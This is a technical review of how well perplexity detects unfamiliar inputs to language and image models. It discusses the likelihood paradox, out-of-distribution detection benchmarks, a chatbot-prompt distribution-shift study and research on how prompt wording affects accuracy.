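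One of the three types, PixelCNN, predicts the values in an image one at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compared an ordinary PixelCNN with a restricted version that could use only values within three pixels of the one it was predicting. After training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.12 bits on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on images of house numbers. The restricted model had losses of 3.25 and 2.13. Seeing the rest of the image therefore lowered the loss by only 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10 and not at all on house numbers. Most of the predictive power came from local patterns, such as smooth areas and edges, which all photographs share.

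Something similar probably happens in text, where familiar and unfamiliar requests share local patterns such as spelling, grammar and stock phrases. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Wall Street Journal* comparison, a little context brought most of the improvement in perplexity, although modern models benefit much more from distant context than the simple models in that test.

### The dispute over the cause

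Image models trained on CIFAR-10 give pictures of house numbers a higher probability density than photographs of animals, yet they don't generate house numbers. (Density is probability per unit of volume, the continuous counterpart of a single string's probability.) *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes the typical set as the explanation. The paper compares an image model to a bell-shaped distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but with 3,072 dimensions nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it. On this view, house numbers, like the run of 100 heads, have a high density but lie outside the region where nearly all samples fall.

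Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that this treats house numbers as possible outputs of a familiar source of photographs, even though that source would never produce them in an infinite sample. They also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In the coin example, one could replace a single sequence with ten tails in the set with all heads. The set would stay the same size and become slightly more probable, but all heads would now count as normal. This is a fair objection to defining familiarity by the typical set, but the most probable outcome can still be one that almost never occurs.

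Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame errors in the model instead. If the true probability of a house number is zero, a perfect model would detect every one, and any model that gives them a high density must be wrong. They use a small example to show how a good model could make this error. Suppose the familiar source chooses evenly among a million items, and the model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 items that the source never produces. Each foreign item now has a probability of one in a million, while each familiar item has 0.99 in a million, so the model ranks every foreign item as more normal than every familiar one. But its loss on familiar items rises by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the items it generates are familiar. With only 100 foreign items, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking and raises the loss by 0.0001 nats.

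Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the paradox to entropy. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their entropy is presumably lower, which would explain both the one-way pattern and the very low loss on flat colours. They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate for images. They also acknowledge that if the two sources share no images, a perfect model would have an infinite KL divergence on house numbers. Since the measured losses are finite, model error is probably part of the cause.

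The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Model error explains why the KL divergence is only moderate, and a moderate divergence can go unnoticed because of entropy.

Later experiments support parts of both explanations. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added random noise to house numbers before scoring them with a model trained on CIFAR-10. A small amount of noise raised the AUROC from very low to almost 100%. The entropy explanation predicts this, but noisy house numbers also look less like CIFAR-10 images, so some of the improvement may come from a higher KL divergence.

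Lu and colleagues trained models on a single, very complex CIFAR-10 image, then ranked the whole test set by probability and found that the simplest images still ranked highest. For iGPT, which predicts images in sequence with the same kind of network as GPT language models, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of a model trained on the full dataset. One complex image is very unlikely to have taught the model that simple images are common, so the bias seems to come largely from how these networks generalise. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flow models, a newer type of image generator.

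Kamkari and colleagues attribute the paradox to volume. Simple images have fewer ways to vary, so they lie in a thinner region of the space of possible images. A model can give that region a very high density and still almost never generate anything from it, because the region has almost no volume. They reject poor model fit as the explanation, partly because their models also gave unfamiliar images a higher density than the models' own samples. However, this result doesn't rule out model error, because the million-item example produces the same pattern. Nearly all of that model's samples are familiar items, which have a lower probability than the foreign ones.

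Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, which is that density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Every size has the same density if one records the side, but if one records the area, a square with a side of 0.1 metres has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9 metres. Both densities are correct for the same squares. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give the points almost any densities, so a perfect density can't identify anomalies without further assumptions about what counts as one.

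They also doubt that images of house numbers have zero probability under the CIFAR-10 source, since even slight random noise in the photographs would give every image a nonzero probability. The disagreement with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore depends on an assumption about the true source that nobody can test from a finite set of images.

### Which explanations apply to text

The entropy equation holds exactly for text. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state it for both discrete and continuous data, and the four-symbol example is a small language. A predictable source can therefore have a low perplexity despite a large mismatch, whatever caused the image results.

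Model error can also explain low perplexity on unfamiliar text, and there is even more room for such error in text. A typical tokeniser has perhaps 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000 strings that repeat one token 100 times. If ordinary prose has an entropy of 3 nats per token, there are roughly 10¹³⁰ typical passages of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Suppose a model gives each repeated string a probability of 10⁻²⁰. These strings have a perplexity of 1.6, compared with 20 for ordinary prose, but together they take up only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the total probability. Taking that much probability away from prose raises the model's loss on prose by far too little to matter in training. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the repeated strings less probable, unless the training data happens to contain such strings.

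The argument that familiar and unfamiliar sources never overlap is weaker for text than for photographs, because a guest could paste a sonnet or a software licence into a hotel chat, even by accident. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that if two sources can produce the same item, no detector can separate them perfectly, and an imperfect model of the familiar source can detect unfamiliar items better than a perfect one. They treated a trained Glow model as the true source, trained a second model on its samples, and used both to detect photographs of celebrities. The true source had an AUROC of 96% and the second model 98%. So a scoring model that predicts familiar text better is not necessarily a better detector.

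Applying typical sets to text requires more caveats. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues that the perplexity of any long string generated by a language model must satisfy a version of the rule that governs the coin. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that the usual definition of a typical set assumes the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same from one position to the next, and ergodic, meaning that one long sample eventually shows the average behaviour of the whole source.

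Human prompts don't all have losses near the average, even when they are long. Suppose half of an operator's prompts are code with a mean loss of 1 nat per token, and the other half are lists of names with a mean loss of 5. The overall average is 3, but hardly any prompt has a loss near 3, and making the prompts longer won't bring them closer to it. A test that accepted only prompts near the average would reject nearly all the ordinary traffic, and might accept an unfamiliar prompt with a loss of 3. In the 2019 typicality study's image experiments, a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of losses as new faces, so neither a high nor a low loss could separate them.

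Volume and density don't apply directly to text, because each string has its own probability and renaming the strings doesn't change their probabilities. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that text also involves arbitrary choices, such as how to split it into tokens and which language to write it in. Two strings with the same meaning still count as separate outcomes.

Suppose one request in 100 asks for a late checkout, and guests word it in a million equally likely ways. Each wording then has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Another request makes up only one in a million, but everyone who makes it copies the same sentence from a form, so that sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁶. A perfect language model would give that sentence 100 times the probability of any one wording of the late checkout request. To tell which request is rarer, the operator would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings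 of each, but a language model's score covers only the wording it is given.

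## How well does perplexity separate familiar from unfamiliar text in experiments?

Perplexity separates two bodies of text well when they differ in style or genre, but much less well when they differ only in topic. With one small model, the AUROC was 99% for distinguishing sentences from film reviews from reviews of local businesses, but 60% for distinguishing some categories of news from others on the same website. On repetitive text, the AUROC can fall far below 50%, which means that unfamiliar text usually has lower perplexity than familiar text.

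### Changes of style and changes of topic

These figures come from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, which compares two detectors on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar English datasets. The first detector is the perplexity of GPT-2 small after fine-tuning on the familiar dataset. The second is the confidence of RoBERTa, a model of similar size, which Arora, Huang and He trained to sort the familiar texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. They measured confidence as the probability the classifier gave the class it rated most likely, and treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text.

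Twelve of the pairs are mainly background shifts. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews. SST-2 has one or two sentences about a film, IMDB has whole paragraphs about films, and Yelp covers businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier predicts whether the first implies the second. The last two rows of the table are semantic shifts, which the team made by splitting a dataset by class. For news, the five most common HuffPost categories were familiar and the other 36 unfamiliar. For DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia text, 4 of the 14 classes were familiar.

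| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Accuracy on familiar | Accuracy on unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
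| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| News, 5 categories | News, 36 others | 60.2% | 78.9% | – | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 others | 75.4% | 88.8% | – | – |

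Perplexity beat confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs and lost on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general claim about semantic shift, but Arora, Huang and He also varied the size of each kind of shift. For background shift, they padded SST-2 sentences with 25 to 200 words of unrelated text, taken from Wikipedia for the familiar set and from online comments for the unfamiliar set. Perplexity worked better as they added more text. For semantic shift, they started with 40 news categories in the familiar set and moved them to the unfamiliar set ten at a time, which made confidence the better detector.

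Their explanation is that a classifier's confidence ignores anything unrelated to its classes. If a text's background features are independent of the features that depend on its class, they cancel out of the class probability:

`p(class | text) ∝ p(class-related features | class) · p(class)`

Perplexity depends on both class-related and background features, so a change of genre raises it, but ordinary variation in genre can also hide a change in the class-related features. The team checked this on simulated data with 200 features and exactly known probabilities, so that poor model training couldn't affect either detector. With 40 class-related features and 160 background features, confidence detected semantic shifts better than perplexity did, but it couldn't detect background shifts at all.

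How well perplexity separates two genres also depends on which one is familiar to the model. Arora, Huang and He ran 20 further tests between the genres within MNLI, which include fiction, government text, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine *Slate*. Perplexity separated the genres better than confidence did in every test, with AUROCs from 60.6% to 92.7%. With fiction as the familiar genre, the AUROC for *Slate* was 81.6%, but with *Slate* as the familiar genre, the AUROC for fiction was 60.6%. A magazine covers many subjects in many styles, so a model fine-tuned on it probably assigns high perplexity to less text. Telephone conversations were the easiest genre to detect whichever written genre was familiar.

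The perplexity detector had very high false positive rates even in some tests where its AUROC was fairly good. With IMDB as the familiar dataset, it had to flag 70.2% of IMDB reviews to catch 95% of Yelp reviews. For the news categories, it had to flag 88.5% of the familiar articles to reach the same recall. On DBPedia, perplexity flagged fewer familiar texts than confidence did at this recall, although its AUROC was 13 points lower.

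### Detection and accuracy

The accuracy columns show that classifiers often remained accurate on text that perplexity easily detected as unfamiliar. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on new SST-2 sentences, yet perplexity separated the two datasets almost perfectly. Perplexity did about as well (94.6%) when SNLI was familiar and RTE unfamiliar, but accuracy fell by 22.6 points. An operator who saw only the perplexities could not have told which change had reduced accuracy.

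This also makes the confidence detector look worse than it was. Its AUROC of 57.5% on Yelp is close to guessing, but the classifier was as accurate on Yelp as on SST-2, so equal confidence was justified. The low score is a failure if the detector is meant to notice that the inputs have changed. If it is only meant to catch wrong answers, flagging every business review would be a nuisance. Arora, Huang and He suggest that when a shift is mostly in the background, adapting the model to the new domain may be better than trying to detect the shift.

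### Repetition and small edits

The same team tested both detectors on eight challenge sets, which other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One contains IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. The other seven test whether a classifier can tell if one sentence implies another, and MNLI was the familiar dataset for those.

| Challenge set | How it differs from the familiar text | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
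|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews | Small edits reverse the verdict | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| HANS | Sentences built from templates | 98.3% | 55.0% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" once | 42.4% | 61.7% |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times | 19.6% | 51.6% |
| Spelling errors | Misspells one word | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs about quantities | 27.5% | 75.8% |
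| Antonyms | Second sentence swaps in an opposite | 4.5% | 55.3% |

Repetition explains the lowest figures. In the antonym set, the second sentence repeats the first except for a word with the opposite meaning, so GPT-2 can predict most of it by copying. Adding a meaningless phrase five times also made the text look more normal, an effect of low entropy. Arora, Huang and He warn that attackers could use repetition to evade a perplexity-based detector.

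Overlap between the sentences doesn't always have this effect. HANS examples also reuse many words from the first sentence in the second, but perplexity detected them almost perfectly, presumably because of their unusual templates. Misspellings normally raise the loss, so the AUROC for spelling errors should have been slightly above 50%. It was 43.9%, which suggests that the altered examples also differed from the comparison texts in some other way.

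### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's outputs instead of its inputs. With their BBC summariser, the perplexities for BBC articles overlapped heavily with those for other texts, even very different ones. The AUROC was 42.4% for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 66.5% for articles from 38 other news publications, and between 80% and 91% for online forum posts and casual conversations.

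The results were worse for a model that translated English into French. The AUROC was below 50% on six of nine unfamiliar collections, including 36.3% for medical text and 34.3% for text about information technology.

Ren and colleagues proposed using embeddings instead, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token internally. Their method averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text and measures the distance from this average to the averages for the training texts, adjusting for how much those vary in each direction. It then subtracts the same kind of distance measured to a broad sample of web text. Applied to the input, this raised the AUROC for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to 82.8%. A simple classifier trained to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of web text reached 99.7%. The team also combined their distance measure with perplexity to decide when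 a model should decline to answer.

None of these methods detected legal text as unfamiliar to the translation model. The legal collection shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test collection did. 48.8% of its distinct words also appeared in the training data, so it may have been unfamiliar only by label.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated many of these tests in 2026. Their summarisation results were similar, with an AUROC of 41.7% for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Their translation results were very different, although they used the same type of model and the same data. Perplexity had an AUROC of 91.3% for both information technology text and film subtitles, compared with 34.3% and 35.9% in the earlier tests. Across the eight collections that both teams used, the mean AUROC was 72% in the new tests and 46% in the old ones.

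Hofmann and colleagues explain why perplexity should work better for translation than for summarisation. A source sentence allows few good translations, while an article allows many good summaries, so the perplexity of summaries varies a lot even on familiar articles. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for why two tests of translation disagree. One known difference is that the earlier model trained for two million steps and the later one for 100,000. If choices like that can move the AUROC from 34% to 91%, a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

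### A test against a whole pretraining corpus

Most of these experiments define familiar text by a fine-tuning dataset. Hofmann and colleagues also ran a test in which the familiar text was all of the model's training data. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. This time they scored inputs and compared perplexity with their own method, AP-OOD.

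AP-OOD also measures how far a text's embeddings lie from those of the training texts, but it gives some tokens more weight than others. In the paper's toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no method that uses only the plain average can separate them. AP-OOD learns a set of directions from the familiar texts. For each direction, it averages the text's token embeddings, giving more weight to tokens that point that way, and compares the result with the same weighted average over the whole training set. The score is the sum of the squared differences. In the summarisation test, replacing the weighting with plain averaging lowered the mean AUROC from 99% to 84%.

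The last two columns of the table give the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector missed when the threshold let 95% of familiar texts pass.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity AUROC | AP-OOD AUROC | Missed by perplexity | Missed by AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 65.1% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| Companies' annual reports | 48.3% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5% | 91.8% | 68.6% | 40.3% |
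| Hospital records | 85.9% | 86.4% | 65.2% | 57.4% |
| Twitter posts | 99.2% | 99.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Mean | 77.6% | 86.7% | 59.3% | 55.8% |

Perplexity was nearly perfect at flagging Twitter posts as unfamiliar but no better than guessing on annual reports. The reports are formal English prose, and the Pile may well contain much similar writing, so it isn't clear that a good detector should flag them. If we know the whole training corpus, we know what counts as familiar, but a separately collected dataset may still resemble that corpus.

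Nearly all of AP-OOD's nine-point advantage in mean AUROC comes from the 4chan posts and the annual reports. Yet with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD missed more of both than perplexity did. Most 4chan posts got a higher AP-OOD score than most Pile texts, which raises the AUROC, but few scored above the threshold that 5% of Pile texts exceed. A corpus as varied as the Pile has many strange texts of its own. An operator who can't tolerate more than 5% false alarms would have done better with perplexity on those two collections.

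Against embedding methods other than AP-OOD, perplexity also did better here than in the summarisation tests. Three of those methods had mean AUROCs between 65% and 69%, below perplexity's 77.6%. Perplexity is simpler to use than AP-OOD because it needs only token probabilities, while AP-OOD needs the model's internal embeddings and a large sample of familiar text.

### Larger models

A larger scoring model doesn't necessarily help. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B and versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They mainly propose a ratio between two models' probabilities, but they also report how well a text's probability works alone. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and SST-2 sentences as the unfamiliar text, the AUROC for that probability alone was about 1%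 for all three models.

The team traced this failure to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so the short unfamiliar sentences looked far more normal. GPT-2 small had the same problem in the 2021 experiments by Arora, Huang and He. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, made far more difference than using a model 60 times the size. With IMDB as the familiar dataset, the AUROC for SST-2 was near zero when they used the probability of the whole text and 96.9% when they used perplexity.

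Zhang and colleagues got much better results on short requests to digital assistants, where length probably matters less. The unfamiliar requests had purposes absent from the familiar set. In one dataset, requests about the weather and restaurant bookings were unfamiliar, and five other kinds were familiar. The AUROC on that dataset was 91% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 94% with a 13-billion-parameter model. It was about 96% on a second dataset and 82% on a third, with almost no difference between the two model sizes.

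These are semantic shifts, yet the scores are well above the 60% and 75% in the earlier experiments, probably because a new purpose brings new vocabulary. A phrase like "table for four" or "rain tomorrow" makes up a large share of the tokens in a ten-word request, while a news article from a new category is still mostly ordinary journalistic prose.

The same team also tried to detect spam without using any examples of it. The AUROC was 96% for spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, but 72% for spam in a collection of emails from Enron. Because the score was the probability of the whole message, differences in message length may have affected both figures.

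In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The best detector measured the similarity of two texts by the angle between their embeddings. The researchers attribute this to LLaMA's embeddings spreading out evenly in all directions, whereas those of smaller models like BERT cluster in a few.

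All of these models are far weaker than the chat assistants of 2026. Hofmann and colleagues point out that large models are trained on such broad data that it is hard to find unfamiliar text to test them on.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the pattern arises because perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens. A change of style raises the loss of nearly every token a little, while a change of topic may raise it for only a few.

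Suppose token losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The mean loss of familiar 100-token texts then has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. A new style that raises every token's loss by 0.6 nats moves the mean by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 92%. A new topic that raises the loss of only five tokens by 3 nats each moves the mean by 0.15 nats, or half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 64%.

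Varied familiar text makes both tasks harder. If kinds of familiar text also differ in predictability, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the two AUROCs fall to about 80% and 58%. Longer texts reduce the noise from individual tokens but not these differences, so even with texts of unlimited length, the AUROC for the new style would be only about 86%. This variation may be why perplexity did worse when the familiar text was *Slate* or the Pile than when it was SST-2, a collection of short sentences on a single subject.

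The example assumes that unfamiliar text always has a higher loss, but repetitive text and the summaries of CNN articles did not have a higher loss. It also leaves out the differences between models that presumably caused the conflicting translation results.

### From datasets to single prompts

When a test compares two datasets, a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from, even if nothing in the text is new. To check how easy their datasets were to separate, Arora, Huang and He trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labelled examples from both sides of each pair. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on every background pair and 99.6% on DBPedia, so individual words were enough to identify almost any text's dataset. But the classifier reached only 72% on the pair of news datasets, and perplexity also did worst on this pair.

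A new request to a chatbot usually lacks such clues, because it comes through the same interface as every other message and the person may write as they always do. The closest case in the experiments is a set of film reviews that people edited to reverse the verdict without changing the style, length or subject. Perplexity's AUROC on these was 53.5%. The comparison is rough, since a review with the opposite verdict is hardly a new kind of review.

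Dataset labels also can't show whether perplexity ranks individual texts by how new they are. In the Pythia test, the AUROC of 99.2% for Twitter posts would be the same even if the most original tweets had the lowest perplexity among the tweets.

Haller and colleagues found a correlation between perplexity and how often word sequences appear in the training data. This comes closer to measuring familiarity itself, but the correlation is between averages rather than individual texts. A more direct test would take ordinary requests from a system's logs and have people pair each one with a new request of similar length and style, for something the system has never handled. The test would then count how often the new request in each pair had higher perplexity.

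## Does perplexity track changes in real use, and does it predict worse answers?

In a large test on real chatbot prompts, average perplexity changed little between periods and between groups of users, although other measures showed clear differences. Prompts with higher perplexity get worse answers in some experiments, but the link is weak for individual prompts. When a model answers unfamiliar questions, lower perplexity on its own answers can go with worse performance.

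### A year of chatbot prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied what happens when a model is trained on some people's prompts and then receives prompts from other people, or from the same service at a later date. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of prompts from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. They kept the first prompt and response of each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs from April 2023 to May 2024, and split them in three ways.

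- **Time:** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month and faced test prompts from a later one. This gave 64 settings.
- **User group:** They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, using IP addresses to tell users apart. Eight groups had enough data, which gave 56 settings.
- **Place:** They chose nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, which gave 72 settings.

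The 192 settings used 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5) on each, making 81 models. In every setting, they then used four measures to compare 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts.

MAUVE compares the embeddings of the two samples and is close to 1 when they are alike. The Δ-score is the chance that a test prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean a larger shift. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the samples share. Perplexity measures how poorly the model fine-tuned on the training prompts predicts the test prompts. As a baseline, Seegmiller and Preum applied all four measures to 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection.

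To measure performance, they fine-tuned a second model, the oracle, on data from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The last three columns show how the first model did against the oracle.

| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity score | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
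| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | – | – | – |

The values in the perplexity column are below 1, so they can't be ordinary perplexities. The paper doesn't explain the scale, so the values can only be compared with each other. The score for time was slightly above the random baseline, and the score for user groups was below it, so a new group of users looked a little more familiar than a random sample. The score for place averaged about twice the baseline, but it varied so much between settings that its standard deviation (0.02) was as large as the average. MAUVE clearly separated all three splits from the baseline.

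Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining weakens the signal, because a model trained on a vast amount of text assigns high perplexity to few prompts. This is plausible because they fine-tuned each model for one pass over 5,000 or 10,000 prompts and updated only a small set of added weights, so its predictions still depended mostly on pretraining. They didn't test the idea on a model with less pretraining.

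Low entropy may also have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that heavy users often resent the same template with small changes. Templates are easy to predict, so a group that relies on them can have low perplexity even if its prompts differ greatly from the training data. The higher score for place may partly reflect language, since one of the Paris prompts was in French even though the collection was supposed to be all English.

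### What a 73% loss rate means

Averaged over the three splits, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracles, which Seegmiller and Preum call a large performance drop. The loss rate shows how often training on the target group gave a better answer, but not how much better. A model whose answers were always slightly less detailed than the oracle's could lose nearly every comparison without making a factual error, so a 73% loss rate does not imply any particular fall in accuracy.

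The most puzzling result is that user groups shifted least by MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU, yet the models lost 87% of comparisons there and only 44% in the time settings, where the shift was larger. The design probably explains some of this. In the time settings, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the test month. For test prompts from month 5, only about a sixth of its training data came from month 5, and half came from months 0 to 2. A model trained on months 0 to 2 was therefore compared with an oracle trained on rather similar data. In the user-group settings, the oracle trained only on the target group. Its training data did not include the test prompts, but a heavy user's near-identical prompts could have ended up in both sets, in which case the oracle would have trained on almost the same task.

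Seegmiller and Preum report no loss rate for random splits, which would help separate the losses caused by the shift from those caused by the procedure. Within a single split, the loss rate and MAUVE tended to move together. Both the shift and the loss rate increased with the gap between training and test months. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on the California prompts.

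An operator watching only average perplexity would have seen nothing unusual when a new group of users arrived. If the loss rates are even roughly right, a model trained on the new group's prompts would usually have served those users better.

### Different wordings of the same task

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether prompts with higher perplexity get worse answers. Small changes in an instruction can have large effects. When they asked OPT 175B, a language model from Meta, to sort news articles by topic, "What is this piece of news regarding?" gave 40.9% accuracy, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" gave 71.2%. They proposed that models do better with instructions that resemble their training data. They first searched OPT's training data for exact matches, but found only 9 of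 their 108 instructions for this task, so they used perplexity to estimate the resemblance instead.

For each task, they wrote a few instructions by hand and produced about 100 more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. They combined each instruction with the same 1,000 inputs, such as news articles, and averaged the perplexities of the resulting 1,000 prompts. The table shows the correlation between this average and accuracy. A negative value means instructions with lower perplexity worked better.

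| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical correctness (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The correlation was strong for AG News and absent or reversed for some other tasks. Translating single words gave more consistent results. With OPT 175B, the correlation between perplexity and the probability of the correct translation was between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine languages. This was partly because instructions that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and worked better. Among these instructions, the correlation weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

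Gonen and colleagues used the finding to choose instructions without labelled data. Average accuracy with the three lowest-perplexity instructions was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the handwritten ones for OPT, and 2.3 points higher for Bloom. The effect varied widely between tasks, and with Bloom, accuracy rose by 10 points on Newspop but fell by 12.5 points on AG News.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, found that a prompt's perplexity didn't predict how accurately a model would answer. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature at a time, such as the tense, the verb "can" or "must", or a synonym for "review", and tested five models on six datasets. Wording had a large effect on accuracy. With OPT 30B, for example, replacing "may" with "might" lowered average accuracy on film reviews from SST-2 by 16 points. Rare synonyms often gave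 better results than common ones.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. The only dataset they share is IMDB, where Gonen and colleagues also found that lower perplexity didn't help OPT's accuracy. Leidinger and colleagues also made smaller changes to their prompts, which probably narrowed the range of perplexities, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation.

Both experiments kept the task and the inputs fixed and varied how the experimenter asked, so neither tests whether perplexity can detect unfamiliar requests. Gonen and colleagues also limited their claim to reasonable instructions for a single task. Their results can help someone choose between two ways of asking for a news topic, but they don't show that a low-perplexity request for a news topic will go better than a higher-perplexity request for a knitting pattern.

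### Improbable prompts and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better when the text involved was probable, even on tasks with a single correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as reversing a list of words, counting, and decoding simple ciphers, and varied the probability of the input and of the correct answer separately.

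The probability of the answer had a large effect on accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a cipher when the original was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the words of a sentence were reversed, it correctly restored their order for 97% of likely sentences and 53% of unlikely ones. The probability of the input mattered much less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in the cipher and 11% of unlikely ones, but input probability had no statistically significant effect on three other tasks (reversal, acronyms and translation into Pig Latin). In counting, its effects were mostly tiny and went in both directions.

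The cipher shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. A decoding prompt should have much higher perplexity than an encoding prompt, because it contains gibberish instead of an ordinary sentence. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. A filter that treated high prompt perplexity as a sign of likely failure would have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

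Input probability did have a large effect when the model had to recall a fact about the input. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures whose names appear most often on web pages and 23% of those whose names appear least often. An uncommon name may raise a prompt's loss, but it would raise it just as much if the user only wanted the name at the top of a letter.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how familiar the task was, which perplexity would hardly reflect. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is common on the web because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. The two instructions differ by only two digits, but when given the number 328, GPT-4 got the first calculation right and the second wrong.

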